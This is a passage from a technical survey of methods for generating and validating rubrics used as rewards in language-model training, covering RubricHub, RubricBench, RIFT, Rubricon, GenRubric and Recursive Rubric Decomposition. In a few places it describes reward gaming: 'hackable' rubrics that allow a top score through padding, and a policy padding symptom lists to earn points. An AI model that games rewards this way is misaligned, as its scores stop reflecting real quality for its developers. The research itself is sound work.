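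Retrieval also requires a stock of good rubrics in the same field, so it reduces the experts' work but does not replace it. A variant in *From Cases to Criteria* (2026) retrieves individual criteria instead of whole rubrics. This gives the model more precise examples, but a criterion such as "explains why" is then retrieved without the one that specifies what needs explaining.

### Several drafts, merged and sharpened

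RubricHub combines several of these kinds of evidence in what Li and colleagues call coarse-to-fine generation. They start by having different models, including GPT-5.1 and Gemini 3 Pro Preview, draft rubrics from the question and a reference answer. They use several models because each has blind spots and may reject good answers that look different from its own.

A model then merges the drafts. It may combine two criteria only if they mean exactly the same thing, so "the code compiles" and "the code compiles without warnings" remain separate. If the combined criteria have different weights, the model keeps the higher one.

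Several good answers may still score close to the maximum on the merged rubric. In the last stage, a model reads two high-scoring answers and writes stricter criteria that could separate them. For example, a criterion that code be correct might lead to another that it handle a particular edge case efficiently. Li and colleagues add the new criteria to the merged rubric. They produced rubrics for about 110,000 questions this way, averaging more than 30 criteria for medical and writing tasks.

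To test the stages, they trained Qwen3-14B-Base with each version of the rubrics, using gpt-oss-120B as the judge. LLMEval-Med is another medical benchmark.

| Rubrics used in training | HealthBench | LLMEval-Med |
|---|---|---|
| Simple drafts by GPT-5.1 | 60.9 | 71.7 |
| Adding reference answers and writing rules | 63.8 | 74.1 |
| Adding merged drafts from several models | 65.0 | 75.6 |
| Adding stricter criteria | 66.2 | 79.5 |

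Every stage raised scores on both benchmarks, though some gains were only about one point. The largest gain on HealthBench came from two changes made together, so the reference answers may account for only part of it.

Li and colleagues also wrote new rubrics for the questions from *Rubrics as Rewards* and trained the same model on each version. The model scored 47.7 on HealthBench with the original medical rubrics and 62.1 with the new ones. Newer models wrote the new rubrics, so the 14.4-point difference does not measure the effect of the coarse-to-fine method alone.

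Rubrics with only positive criteria gave a HealthBench score of 66.2, compared with 63.2 when the researchers also included negative criteria as penalties. They attribute the lower score to the judge, which was less accurate on negative criteria.

The method's rules require that criteria not overlap or depend strongly on one another, but the sharpening stage adds stricter versions of existing criteria, which do both. Suppose the ibuprofen rubric has "lists warning signs of bleeding" with a weight of 2, and sharpening adds "lists warning signs and says which need emergency care" with a weight of 3. Any answer that meets the second criterion also meets the first. The sum still works as a scale, with 0, 2 or 5 points for increasingly complete answers. But sharpening shifts weight towards whatever subjects happened to distinguish the two sample answers. In this example, warning signs now count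 for as much as the bleeding warning in c1, although nobody decided that they were equally important.

Long rubrics also require more judgments per question. Li and colleagues sampled eight answers to each question in training, so 30 criteria would require 240 judgments.

### Resemblance to human rubrics

Dhole measured how closely generated rubrics resemble physicians' rubrics on 300 HealthBench questions. Dhole scored each generated criterion by its similarity to the closest physicians' criterion and averaged the scores, then did the same starting from the physicians' criteria and combined the two averages into an F1 score. Dhole calculated similarity both from shared words and from ratings of similarity in meaning by a small model, Qwen3-4B.

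In a second test, Dhole checked whether the generated and human rubrics lead to similar scores. Qwen3-14B wrote all the generated rubrics. Qwen3-4B judged one physician-written answer to each question against both rubrics, and Dhole calculated the rank correlation between the two sets of scores.

| How the model produced the rubric | Shared words (ROUGE-L) | Similar meaning | Correlation of scores |
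|---|---|---|---|
| Question alone | 0.192 | 0.521 | 0.426 |
| With random example rubrics | 0.237 | 0.548 | 0.466 |
| After fine-tuning on human rubrics | 0.253 | 0.481 | 0.457 |
| After reinforcement learning | 0.248 | 0.551 | 0.331 |
| With retrieved rubrics, reasoning first | 0.245 | 0.558 | 0.495 |
| With retrieved rubrics, no reasoning | 0.269 | 0.567 | 0.545 |

Retrieval gave the best results on all three measures, but relevance was only part of the reason. When both versions reasoned before writing, using retrieved examples instead of random ones raised the correlation only from 0.466 to 0.495. Turning off the reasoning raised it further, to 0.545.

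The results also show that a rubric's text can become more similar to human rubrics without its scores doing the same. The reinforcement learning rewarded the model mainly for similarity to human rubrics, and similarity increased, but the correlation of scores fell to 0.331, below even that of the question-only rubrics. Fine-tuning brought the wording closer to the physicians' than random examples did, but gave a slightly lower correlation. One possible reason is that the similarity measures compare the text of the criteria and not their points. A criterion with the right words but the wrong sign counts as a close match, even though it has the opposite effect on the score.

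Dhole also counted missing and invented criteria. A human criterion counts as missing if its similarity to every generated criterion is below 0.2, and a generated criterion counts as invented if its similarity to every human criterion is below 0.2.

| | Question alone | Retrieved rubrics |
|---|---|---|
| Human criteria missed | 56.4% | 41.2% |
| Generated criteria invented | 55.7% | 41.6% |
| Pairs of generated criteria that overlap | 12.6% | 17.0% |

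These rates probably overstate the problem. Given the cut-off of 0.2, they are much more consistent with the word-overlap scores, which average about 0.2, than with the scores for meaning, which average above 0.5. If the rates were calculated from word overlap, some of the "missed" criteria may be present in different words.

The correlations come from one answer to each of 300 questions, so they measure whether two rubrics agree about which questions received good answers. In training, a rubric is used to rank several answers to the same question, and the correlations do not measure whether two rubrics agree on that ranking.

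### RubricBench

*RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) tests more directly whether generated rubrics lead to the right choices. Its 1,147 pairs of answers come from existing preference collections and cover chat, instruction following, science, programming and safety. People have marked one answer in each pair as better.

Zhang and colleagues kept only difficult pairs of answers. In some, the worse answer is at least 1.5 times as long as the better one, has better formatting or sounds more confident. Others involve questions with unstated requirements, or answers with reasoning mistakes that aren't apparent from the conclusion.

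Nine annotators wrote rubrics for these questions without seeing the answers. Two people worked on each question independently, and a senior reviewer combined their rubrics and removed anything subjective or inessential. Most of the finished rubrics have four to six yes-or-no criteria.

Each judge then chose the better answer under three conditions: without a rubric, with a rubric it had written from the question alone, and with the human rubric. Random guessing would be right about 50% of the time.

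| Judge and rubric writer | No rubric | Generated rubric | Human rubric | Gap between the rubrics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 40.2% | 46.7% | 73.4% | 26.7 |
| DeepSeek-v3.2 | 38.8% | 57.8% | 84.9% | 27.1 |
| GPT-5.1 | 51.5% | 54.6% | 82.9% | 28.3 |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 52.0% | 56.4% | 84.7% | 28.3 |
| Gemini-3-Flash | 56.4% | 58.0% | 85.3% | 27.3 |
| Qwen3.5-Plus | 56.9% | 59.3% | 84.2% | 24.9 |
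| Gemini-3-Pro | 57.3% | 60.4% | 82.5% | 22.1 |

Generated rubrics helped every judge, but human-written rubrics helped far more. A small test with human judges confirms that the rubrics cause most of the difference. On 100 of the pairs, people chose correctly 92% of the time with human-written rubrics and 61% with rubrics written by Gemini.

Gemini-3-Flash's accuracy stayed at about 57% when it used more of its own rubrics for each question, but rose to 75.4% with just two randomly chosen criteria from the human rubric.

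The gap applies to rubrics written from the question alone, so the results do not measure contrastive generation or retrieval. Even the benchmark method called OpenRubric uses only a prompt, without a preferred and a rejected answer. The pairs are deliberately misleading, so the gap may be smaller on ordinary questions. The models in the table date from 2024 to early 2026, and newer ones may do better, although the gap changed little between GPT-4o-mini and most of the stronger models.

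Some of the generated rubrics favoured the wrong answer. One user asked what the savings would be on "120000 for 30 year" but gave no interest rate. The human-written rubric rewarded asking for the rate, while the generated one checked the calculation and so favoured an answer that had assumed a rate of 3%. The calculation should matter only if the user has supplied enough information, and the generated rubric did not include that condition.

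Generated rubrics had the same problem on safety questions. When the right response was a refusal, they often rewarded answers for supplying what the user had asked for. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, accuracy on the safety pairs was between 25% and 29% using generated rubrics, far worse than guessing, and about 90% using human rubrics.

Zhang and colleagues matched the generated criteria with the human ones to see what the generated rubrics lacked. Two criteria matched only if essentially the same answers would satisfy each. The five generation methods reproduced between 26% and 54% of the human criteria. CheckEval, which reproduced the most, starts from general criteria that people have selected.

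Between 54% and 76% of the generated criteria matched nothing in the human rubric. Zhang and colleagues call these hallucinations, which is too strong a term. Some methods write about 15 criteria per question, while most human rubrics have four to six. Even if such a list contained every human criterion once, about two thirds of its entries would have no match. Some of the unmatched criteria could be reasonable points that the annotators considered inessential.

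A judge can reach the wrong verdict even with a correct rubric. In one case, the human-written rubric required a complete piece of replacement code. The judge noted that one answer did not provide it, then chose that answer because its explanation was better. In another, the judge counted how many criteria each answer met, although some criteria were essential. Zhang and colleagues suggest marking which criteria are hard requirements, so that a judge cannot trade them against minor qualities.

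Researchers disagree about whether the main difficulty is finding the right criteria or choosing among them. *The Coverage Selection Gap* (2026) argues that models can generate enough relevant criteria but rank them poorly. The RubricBench results suggest that both are difficult, since even the longest lists missed about half of the human criteria. The order in which a model writes criteria may also matter. In *From Structure to Validity* (2026), GLM-4.7-Flash covered more of the experts' criteria when it started with broad headings and then divided them into specific points than when it wrote a flat list.

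## Testing and improving generated criteria

Developers can test generated criteria before training a model on them. They collect sample answers, have a judge mark every answer against every criterion, and look for criteria that give odd or useless results. Other faults show up only when a person or a model compares the criteria with the question.

### What marks on sample answers reveal

Suppose a judge marks two strong and two weak answers to the ibuprofen question, giving 1 for each criterion met and 0 for each unmet. Criterion c5 is now a positive requirement, and the rubric includes a length limit like one a model might infer from a pair of answers.

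| Criterion | Strong A | Strong B | Weak C | Weak D | Pass rate | Strong minus weak |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Warns of bleeding (c1) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Explains why (c2) | 1 | 1 | 0 | 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| Lists warning signs (c3) | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 25% | 0.5 |
| Advises asking a clinician | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 | 100% | 0 |
| Is shorter than 100 words | 0 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 25% | −0.5 |

A criterion's pass rate is the share of answers that meet it. All four answers advise asking a clinician, so that criterion has a pass rate of 100%. It adds the same amount to every reward and therefore has no effect under GRPO. Dropping it would save judge calls, but the policy could then stop giving this advice later in training without losing reward.

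Discriminative power is how well a criterion separates better answers from worse ones. Some researchers measure it by the variance of the marks. The criteria for warning signs and length both have a variance of 0.19, even though one favours stronger answers and the other favours weaker ones. The last column shows which answers each criterion favours, but calculating it requires knowing beforehand which answers are better.

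Two criteria can receive the same marks on every answer in a sample without being redundant. That happens here with c1 and c2, but the sample has no answer that calls the medicines safe together and still explains what each does to the blood. Such an answer would meet c2 and fail c1.

A criterion's stability is how often different judges give the same answer the same mark. Disagreement often means the criterion is worded vaguely. Judges can also share a mistake, so their agreement is weaker evidence that the criterion is good.

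The marks do not show whether a criterion is valid, meaning whether it belongs in the rubric for this question. If only the two strong answers happened to cite a study by name, "cites a named study" would separate the strong from the weak perfectly, even though the user only wants to know what is safe.

### Eight common faults

*RIFT* (Qi, Dickens and colleagues at the data company Snorkel AI, 2026) catalogues faults in 85 rubrics from five collections, including ResearchRubrics and OpenRubrics. Three experts criticised the rubrics in their own words, and GPT-5.2 proposed initial categories from their comments. The experts then revised the categories over four rounds, until further rubrics revealed no new faults.

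They sorted the faults into three groups: reliability (whether different judges would give the same marks), content validity (whether the rubric covers the right things), and consequential validity (whether its scores are useful and hard to game). In the table, each percentage is the share of rubrics with that fault, and F1 measures how well the best automatic method matched the experts' labels.

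| Group | Fault | Meaning | Expert-written | Generated | Best F1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reliability | Subjective | Uses words like "clear" without saying what counts | 52.6% | 86.7% | 0.93 |
| Reliability | Non-atomic | Bundles several requirements into one item | 26.3% | 60.0% | 0.70 |
| Reliability | Ungrounded | Requires a factual check but gives no facts or method | 42.1% | 46.7% | 0.72 |
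| Content validity | Misaligned or rigid | Tests the wrong thing or is needlessly strict | 63.2% | 20.0% | 0.78 |
| Content validity | Missing criteria | Leaves out something that the prompt requires | 47.4% | 36.7% | 0.71 |
| Consequential validity | Redundant | Counts the same requirement more than once | 26.3% | 23.3% | 0.64 |
| Consequential validity | Low signal | Gives similar scores to answers of different quality | 21.1% | 40.0% | 0.67 |
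| Consequential validity | Hackable | Allows a top score through padding | 0.0% | 13.3% | 0.40 |

Generated rubrics were more often vague or bundled, while expert-written ones were more often too strict. But the percentages are consistent with a sample of only 19 expert-written and 30 generated rubrics, so the smaller differences mean little.

To find the faults automatically, Qi and colleagues had GPT-5.2 or Gemini 3 Pro apply the definitions to 50 other rubrics, either once or five times with a majority vote. They also tried indirect signals, such as how often several models using the same rubric choose the same answer.

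A single run of GPT-5.2 reached an F1 of 0.86 for detecting subjective wording, and a majority vote of five Gemini runs reached 0.925. About three quarters of the rubrics in the table have this fault. If the share is similar in the test set, labelling every rubric "subjective" would score about 0.85, almost as high as GPT-5.2's score. The 0.78 for misaligned or rigid rubrics is stronger evidence, since labelling every rubric with that fault would score only about 0.54. Neither model correctly identified any hackable rubrics. The researchers also chose each method's cut-off to give the best F1 on these same 50 rubrics, so the results would probably be lower on new ones.

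The number of faults in a rubric correlated only weakly with wrong verdicts (0.16). Rubrics had an average of 3.66 faults where a judge disagreed with human preferences and 3.15 where it agreed.

*Are We Grading Properly?* (2026), a study of medical benchmarks, uses the same categories but separates faults in one criterion from faults in the whole rubric. An editor can fix a subjective or bundled criterion without looking at the others, but must read the entire list to find a missing or redundant one.

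Qi and colleagues tell annotators not to call two criteria redundant just because one is a prerequisite for the other. For example, "the code compiles" and "the code passes its tests" are separate criteria, even though code that does not compile cannot pass. By the same reasoning, c1 and c2 are not redundant even if they receive identical marks.

An extended version of the taxonomy adds miscalibrated weighting. One test for it is to calculate the score of an answer that fails one essential requirement but meets all the others. In the ibuprofen rubric, an answer that misses only c1 gets a reward of 0.5. Raising the weight of c1 from 5 to 15 would lower this to 0.25, but no weight would bring it to zero.

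This fault also occurs in rubrics written by people. Qi and colleagues compared the weights in 48 such rubrics with a five-member panel's ratings of how necessary each criterion was. In 10 of them, less necessary criteria tended to have higher weights. When they shifted weight from essential criteria to minor ones, 16 of their 17 automatic quality signals did not change, because those signals depend only on the text.

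Another of their experiments shows how a quality measure can reward bad criteria. Merging several criteria into one raised the criteria's average relevance to the task, because each merged criterion addressed more of the task. A generator trained to maximise average relevance would therefore learn to bundle requirements. The signals also don't cover penalties, gates or other rules that go beyond adding points.

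### Selecting criteria by their marks

In *From Structure to Validity*, Qian, Chen and colleagues tested whether marks on sample answers can identify good criteria. They compared four methods on 750 pairs of answers from RubricBench. In the first, direct generation, they asked a model to write the criteria. In the second, they also told it to make the criteria valid, discriminating and stable across judges.

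The other two methods started from a pool of revised criteria and six sample answers of strong, medium and weak quality. One selected the criteria that scored best on these answers. The other first used a semantic filter to remove criteria that did not fit the task, then selected from the rest in the same way. The final test used only the two RubricBench answers to each question, with Llama-3.3-70B and Qwen2.5-72B as judges.

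| Method | Discriminative power | Variance between judges | Invalid criteria | Accuracy, Llama | Accuracy, Qwen | Average accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Direct generation | 0.511 | 0.275 | – | 48.27% | 47.87% | 48.07% |
| Better instructions | 0.521 | 0.273 | 0% | 49.87% | 47.00% | 48.44% |
| Selection by marks | 0.545 | 0.251 | 17.84% | 48.27% | 49.73% | 49.00% |
| Filter, then selection by marks | 0.530 | 0.263 | 0% | 49.33% | 50.53% | 49.93% |

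Selecting criteria by marks alone gave the best discriminative power and the most stable judgments, but nearly one in five of the selected criteria did not fit the task. Filtering the criteria first made both improvements smaller but produced the highest average accuracy.

The best method's accuracy was only 1.86 points higher than direct generation's, a difference of about 14 of the 750 pairs. An accuracy near 50% on that many pairs has a standard error of about 1.8 points. Testing all the methods on the same pairs makes the comparison somewhat more precise, but the difference could still be due to chance. The methods also ranked differently under the two judges. With Llama, selection by marks was no better than direct generation, and better instructions alone scored highest. All four averages are below the 50% expected from guessing, and far below what judges achieved with RubricBench's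 human-written rubrics.

The share of invalid criteria is the more useful result, because it shows that criteria can work well on sample answers and still be wrong for the question. That share is 0% after filtering only because the filter removes every criterion that fails the validity check.

Qian and colleagues then combined filtering and selection in a larger generator and used the generator's rubrics to train Qwen3-4B on 3,000 questions. The model's HealthBench score rose from 38.14 to 38.93 when it reasoned before answering, and from 34.86 to 35.18 without reasoning. Training with rubrics from a plain prompt barely changed either score.

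### Borrowing from exam design

*CalibratedRubric* (2026) estimates stability and discriminative power statistically. For stability, it counts the sample answers on which all the judges agree and corrects for small samples with a Beta prior, a standard way to add a mild starting assumption to a proportion. With a uniform prior, for example, agreement on 9 of 10 answers gives an estimate of (9 + 1) / (10 + 2), or 0.83, and agreement on 90 of 100 gives 0.89. This method requires no human labels, but it doesn't measure whether the judges are right.

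For discriminative power, CalibratedRubric uses item response theory, which examiners use to analyse test questions. In a common version, the probability that an answer of quality q meets a criterion is:

P = 1 / (1 + e^(−a(q − b)))

The difficulty b is the level of quality at which half of answers meet the criterion. The discrimination a is how steeply the probability rises around that level. The information that a criterion provides about answers of a given quality is then:

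information = a² × P × (1 − P)

With a = 2, a criterion that half of the answers meet has an information value of 1.0, while one that 95% meet has 0.19. CalibratedRubric uses these values to select a small set of criteria within a fixed budget, while requiring a minimum level of agreement between judges.

Yazdani and colleagues apply the same theory to the reward. A criterion's difficulty and discrimination determine how much evidence its verdict provides, so two answers with the same number of points can receive different rewards. The model also predicts which criterion would be most informative to judge next, so fewer judge calls are needed.

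Their approach assumes that all the criteria indicate one shared quality and that better answers are more likely to meet each of them. This assumption is reasonable for c1 but not for c4, because giving a dose has no fixed relation to quality.

### Rubricon's loop

Rubricon, the system by Tkachenko and colleagues, also selects criteria by their marks, but it writes new ones to fill gaps as well. For each question, it starts with five answers from a strong model, GPT-5.1, and three from a weak one, Llama-3.1-8B. GPT-5.1 then drafts five rubrics. A judge marks each answer three times against each criterion, and Rubricon calculates what the researchers call the strong–weak edge:

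edge = pass rate of strong answers − pass rate of weak answers

If all five strong answers warn of bleeding and one of the three weak answers does, the edge of c1 is 1 − 0.33 = 0.67. Rubricon keeps the draft rubric whose criteria have the highest average edge. Scoring the drafts takes roughly 2,500 judgments per question with about 20 criteria per draft, but this is done only once, before training begins.

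Rubricon then adds criteria in four steps:

- It takes useful criteria from the four rejected drafts.
- It splits the prompt into separate requirements and writes criteria for any that the rubric does not fully cover.
- A model writes deliberately poor answers that the rubric might overlook. A reviewer who has not seen the rubric lists their defects, and the missing ones become criteria.
- A model writes an answer intended to meet every criterion. Another reviewer lists what it still lacks, and these omissions become criteria too.

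Rubricon then removes criteria with an edge below −0.10 and any that a model flags as possible for a weak or evasive answer to satisfy. It repeats the adding and pruning in a second round.

Tkachenko and colleagues measured the rank correlation with expert rubrics after each step, averaged over four benchmarks:

| Stage | Correlation | Criteria per rubric |
|---|---|---|
| Average draft | 0.359 | 20.6 |
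| Best draft by edge | 0.364 | 20.6 |
| Adding criteria from other drafts | 0.362 | 23.9 |
| Covering the prompt's requirements | 0.362 | 24.6 |
| Adding defects of poor answers | 0.388 | 28.3 |
| Adding omissions of good answers | 0.395 | 31.0 |
| Pruning | 0.408 | 26.7 |
| Second round | 0.428 | – |

Choosing the best draft made little difference. About half of the first round's improvement came from the deliberately poor answers, which can contain faults that ordinary samples lack. For the ibuprofen question, such an answer might call the combination safe, and Rubricon could add a criterion against that claim. A correct explanation in the same answer would still earn its points. The rules for writing criteria also forbid one criterion from referring to another, as in "explains why, if it has warned of bleeding".

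The edge can be misleading too. A criterion gets a positive edge if it favors any feature that is more common in the strong model's answers, including their length and style. If the strong model often makes a mistake that the weak one avoids, a correct criterion against that mistake has a negative edge, so pruning removes it.

On RubricBench, Rubricon's rubrics gave a higher score to the answer people preferred in 59.8% of the pairs with clearly different scores. A coding agent free to build rubrics its own way reached 59.3%. The standard errors are 1.9 points, so the two results are indistinguishable.

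Rubricon's advantage is clearer in training. Tkachenko and colleagues used GRPO to train Qwen3.5-9B on 1,204 HealthBench questions, once with Rubricon's rubrics and once with rubrics from the strongest competing method, Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD). RRD splits broad criteria into narrower ones and gives less weight to criteria whose scores are correlated. On 500 other questions, graded with the physicians' rubrics, the Rubricon model scored 0.0315 higher (95% confidence interval 0.0207 to 0.0427). It also scored higher when two other models graded the same answers.

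That is a relative advantage of 4.5% over the RRD model, while the Rubricon model improved by 20.5% on its starting point. These figures imply that training with RRD's rubrics achieved about three quarters of that improvement. The main comparison does not include the physicians' own rubrics or Rubricon's unrefined first drafts as rewards, so it does not show how much of the benefit came from the loop. The confidence interval covers variation between questions but not between repeated training runs.

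### Training a model to write rubrics

Rubricon refines every rubric separately. Other researchers use reinforcement learning to train a generator that writes a better rubric in one attempt. What the generator learns depends on which rubrics receive a high reward.

Xu, Liu and colleagues (2026) describe a system called Rubric-ARM in *Alternating Reinforcement Learning for Rubric-Based Reward Modeling in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. It uses two copies of Qwen3-8B, a generator and a judge. The generator writes a rubric from the question, and the judge uses it to choose between two answers. The generator receives a reward of 1 if the judge picks the answer labeled "better", and 0 otherwise. The judge receives the same reward, plus a bonus for addressing each criterion in the required format.

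Training alternates between the judge and the rubric generator, because each would otherwise have to adapt to a model that keeps changing. The judge is trained first, on a fixed rubric for each question. Xu and colleagues argue that the generator's early updates would be noisier, since different rubrics lead to different verdicts.

Rubric-ARM averaged 74.8 across a set of reward-model benchmarks, compared with 70.1 for the OpenRubrics models, which some of the same researchers trained by imitation alone. But the reward depends only on the judge's final choice. A rubric with irrelevant criteria receives full reward if the judge chooses correctly, which it would do half the time by guessing. And if one criterion is enough to identify the better answer, the generator gets no extra reward for covering the other requirements.

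Chen, Li and colleagues (2026), in *GenRubric*, use questions without any preference labels. Their generator writes eight rubrics for each question. A fixed model then writes one answer to satisfy each rubric, and a judge scores every answer against every rubric. The main part of the reward for a rubric is:

comprehensiveness = average over all rubrics of (score of its answer ÷ that rubric's positive points)

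The idea is that an answer written from a narrow rubric will also be narrow and score poorly under the other seven rubrics. For example, if one ibuprofen rubric covers only the warning and its explanation, the answer written from it may omit the warning signs and lose points under rubrics that include them.

Three smaller parts adjust this reward:

| Part of the reward | What it depends on | Coefficient |
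|---|---|---|
| Rubric discrimination | How much the rubric's scores differ across the answers | +0.1 |
| Criterion discrimination | How much a criterion's yes-or-no marks differ across the answers | +0.1 |
| Redundancy | The share of the rubric's criteria with marks identical to this one's | −0.1 |

The last two parts apply to individual criteria, so the training algorithm gives the words of a useful criterion a higher reward than those of a useless one in the same rubric.

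To test the generator, Chen and colleagues compared how its rubrics and experts' rubrics ranked eight answers to each of 700 questions. Rankings from the 8-billion-parameter base model's rubrics had a correlation of 0.169 with the experts' rankings, which rose to 0.324 after the model was trained to imitate existing rubrics. Reinforcement learning that rewarded only comprehensiveness raised the correlation to 0.438, and adding the other three parts of the reward raised it to 0.452, slightly above GPT-5.2's 0.434. Raising any one of the small coefficients to 0.3 or 0.5 lowered it to between 0.409 and 0.428. Agreement with other rubrics was therefore a far better training signal than discriminative power or low redundancy.

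On the same questions, Rubric-ARM's generator scored 0.244, below the 0.261 of its predecessor from OpenRubrics. So the training that made Rubric-ARM better at choosing between two answers did not make its criteria more like an expert's. The comparison puts Rubric-ARM at some disadvantage, because its judge uses the whole rubric to choose a winner, while this test adds up points.

GenRubric's reward cannot detect a requirement that all eight rubrics omit. It also favours longer rubrics, because an answer that covers more topics tends to score higher under the other rubrics. GenRubric's rubrics average 1,253 tokens, compared with 188 for those from the OpenRubrics generator of the same size. The reward does not discourage bundling several requirements into one criterion either. In the paper's Taj Mahal example, one criterion requires at least three architectural features, technical accuracy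 and an explanation of each feature's function.

The redundancy penalty compares the criteria's marks, not their meaning, so it would penalize c1 and c2 whenever the same answers met both. It makes no exception for prerequisites like the one in the Snorkel definition. It would also treat two unrelated safety requirements as redundant if all eight answers met both, because their marks would be identical.

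### Changing the rubric as the policy improves

Tests before training use answers from existing models, but the policy soon produces different ones. *DR Tulu* (Shao, Asai and colleagues, 2025) revises the criteria throughout training. According to Qian and colleagues, it updates the rubric using the current policy's answers, so that the rubric accounts for new abilities and new mistakes. If a policy answering a question about ibuprofen learned to earn points for warning signs by listing as many symptoms as possible, a revised rubric could penalize the padding.

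GRPO can work with a changing rubric because it only compares answers to the same prompt at the same step. But a reward of 0.8 under an early rubric doesn't mean the same thing as 0.8 under a later one, so developers need a fixed test to check whether the policy is improving.

*When Rubrics Backfire* reports that revised criteria can pass standard validation and still shift a judge's preferences in the field where developers want to use it. Accuracy there fell by up to 27.9%, while benchmark performance stayed the same. Such revisions can look like natural refinements that keep the criterion's meaning.

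A different approach is to write criteria for excellent answers from the start. *Chasing the Tail* (Junkai Zhang, Zihao Wang and colleagues, ICLR 2026) derives criteria from strong and varied answers. Tkachenko and colleagues describe its purpose as reducing reward over-optimization, in which the policy's reward keeps rising after its answers have stopped improving. The "tail" is the top end of the quality scale. As training moves the policy's answers towards it, the rubric has to distinguish good answers from better ones, and criteria that only catch obvious failures no longer help.

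The GenRubric results suggest that this is difficult. When Chen and colleagues kept only the three answers that the experts' rubric ranked highest for each question, the correlation fell from 0.452 to 0.209 for their 8-billion-parameter generator and from 0.434 to 0.171 for GPT-5.2. Some drop is likely with any rubric, because three answers of similar quality are harder to rank than eight of mixed quality.

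## What it means for criteria to be independent

Nearly every method described so far ends by adding up points. According to *ExecRubrics* (2026), even recent systems that write or select criteria for each question still largely represent a rubric as a weighted sum of checklist items. A sum treats the criteria as independent, but people use that word for four different claims:

| Claim | Meaning | How an ibuprofen rubric can break it |
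|---|---|---|
| Separate judging | A judge can mark each criterion without looking at the others | "Explains why" does not state what needs explaining |
| Distinct meaning | No two criteria ask for the same thing | One criterion asks for a doctor's advice and another for "professional guidance" |
| Uncorrelated scores | Across many answers, a high mark on one criterion does not predict a high mark on another | Answers that warn of bleeding usually explain it too |
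| Value independence | What a criterion adds to an answer's worth does not depend on which others the answer meets | A correct explanation is worth little in an answer that calls the two medicines safe together |

A rubric can satisfy some of these claims and break others. The reworded c2, about what each drug does to the blood, breaks value independence even though a judge can mark it without looking at c1. Conversely, thorough answers may tend to both list warning signs and mention alcohol, so the two scores are correlated, but each point helps the reader whether or not the other is there.

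The survey by Chen and colleagues defines criteria as "mutually independent units" without choosing among these meanings, but the rest of the definition narrows the choice. It separately requires that a judge can evaluate each criterion independently, so "mutually independent" would be redundant if it meant separate judging. It can't mean uncorrelated scores, because a correlation depends on which answers someone collects, and a rubric exists before there are any answers. Value independence does not fit either, because the survey later points out that real rubrics contain prerequisites and conditions, and that a flat sum goes wrong by ignoring them. If the definition required value independence, those would not count as rubrics.

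The remaining possibility is that independent criteria have distinct meanings, which is also the natural reading of dividing a whole into units. The definition says that "explicit relationships" organise the criteria, so it allows a rubric to record how they depend on one another.

### Why developers want independence

Judging each criterion separately gives the judge narrow questions, which the developer can send in any order or in parallel. When a judge reads many criteria together, its opinion on one can affect its mark on another. Chen and colleagues call this "criteria entanglement" and say longer lists create more opportunities for it. Vague wording has a similar effect, since a judge who can't tell what a criterion requires may fall back on an overall impression of the answer. Developers often compromise to save time. Lv and colleagues, for example, put up to four criteria in each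 request to the judge.

Results are easier to diagnose when each criterion has a distinct meaning. If two criteria both require a clinician's advice, one omission looks like two weaknesses, and a developer may spend effort on a problem that is smaller than it appears.

A sum is also easy to check by hand. In the ibuprofen rubric, changing c2 from unmet to met adds 0.3 to the reward whatever the other marks are. This follows from the formula and does not mean that the explanation is always worth 0.3 to the person who asked.

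Not all of these advantages require value independence. A judge can mark the criteria one at a time, and a formula can then account for their relations, as gates and dependency graphs do. This keeps the narrow questions and the separate diagnoses, though the total becomes harder to check by hand.

For some tasks, it may not be possible even to judge criteria separately. Chen and colleagues cite JudgmentBench, a test on expert legal work, in which rubric scores had a rank correlation of 0.150 with the quality of the answers, compared with 0.908 for comparing answers in pairs. They take this as a sign that legal quality doesn't always divide into separate criteria, though poorly chosen criteria could produce the same result.

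### Removing correlation: Recursive Rubric Decomposition

Much of the technical work on independence concerns correlated scores. The most developed method is Recursive Rubric Decomposition (RRD), which Rubricon beat in training. In *Rethinking Rubric Generation for Improving LLM Judge and Reward Modeling*, Shen, Qiu and colleagues (2026) compare correlated scores to two blood tests, CRP and ESR, that both indicate inflammation. A doctor who counted two raised results as separate pieces of evidence would be too confident.

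RRD builds a rubric for each question in five steps:

1. A model drafts criteria from the question and eight sample answers, four by GPT-4o and four by Gemini 2.5 Pro.
2. If more than two of the eight answers meet a criterion, the model splits it into finer points.
3. One filter removes criteria that favour answers by a weak model, Llama3-8B, over answers by GPT-4o. Another removes criteria that overlap or conflict with existing ones.
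4. The splitting and filtering continue until the filters have rejected 15 proposals.
5. A formula sets the weights.

On one benchmark, the average rubric grew from 7.4 criteria to about 20 by the third round.

Like the sharpening stage in RubricHub, RRD's splitting rule can add dependencies when it splits an essential criterion. All eight strong answers to the ibuprofen question would probably warn of bleeding, so RRD would treat c1 as too broad. It might then add "names the stomach as a likely site", which presupposes the warning.

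Shen and colleagues justify the method with a model of voting. Given two answers, each criterion casts a noisy vote for one of them. Its edge, μ, measures how far its votes lean towards the better answer. The votes also contain noise, and the noise in different criteria may be correlated. In the simplest case, m criteria have equal weights, the same edge, the same noise variance σ² and the same correlation ρ between any two. The chance of a wrong verdict is then at most:

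exp(−m·μ² / (2σ²·[1 + (m − 1)·ρ]))

In this formula, m / [1 + (m − 1)·ρ] works like an effective number of criteria. Ten uncorrelated criteria count as ten, but ten criteria with a correlation of 0.5 count as only 1.8, and with a correlation of 0.9 as 1.1. Adding criteria barely helps if they all repeat the same evidence.

The best weights would depend on each criterion's edge, but measuring the edges requires answers that people have already labelled as better or worse. RRD avoids this by using only the covariance matrix Σ, a table of how much each criterion's scores vary and how much each pair varies together:

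w ∝ Σ^(−1/2) · 1

Here **1** is a list of ones, and ∝ means that only the proportions between the weights matter. Multiplying the scores by Σ^(−1/2), which is called whitening, makes them uncorrelated and gives them equal variance. RRD weights the whitened scores equally, and the formula gives the equivalent weights for the original criteria.

### A worked example with three criteria

Suppose the scores of three criteria have equal variance. The scores of A and B have a correlation of 0.9, and C is uncorrelated with both. After scaling, the matrix is:

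| | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 0.9 | 0 |
| B | 0.9 | 1 | 0 |
| C | 0 | 0 | 1 |

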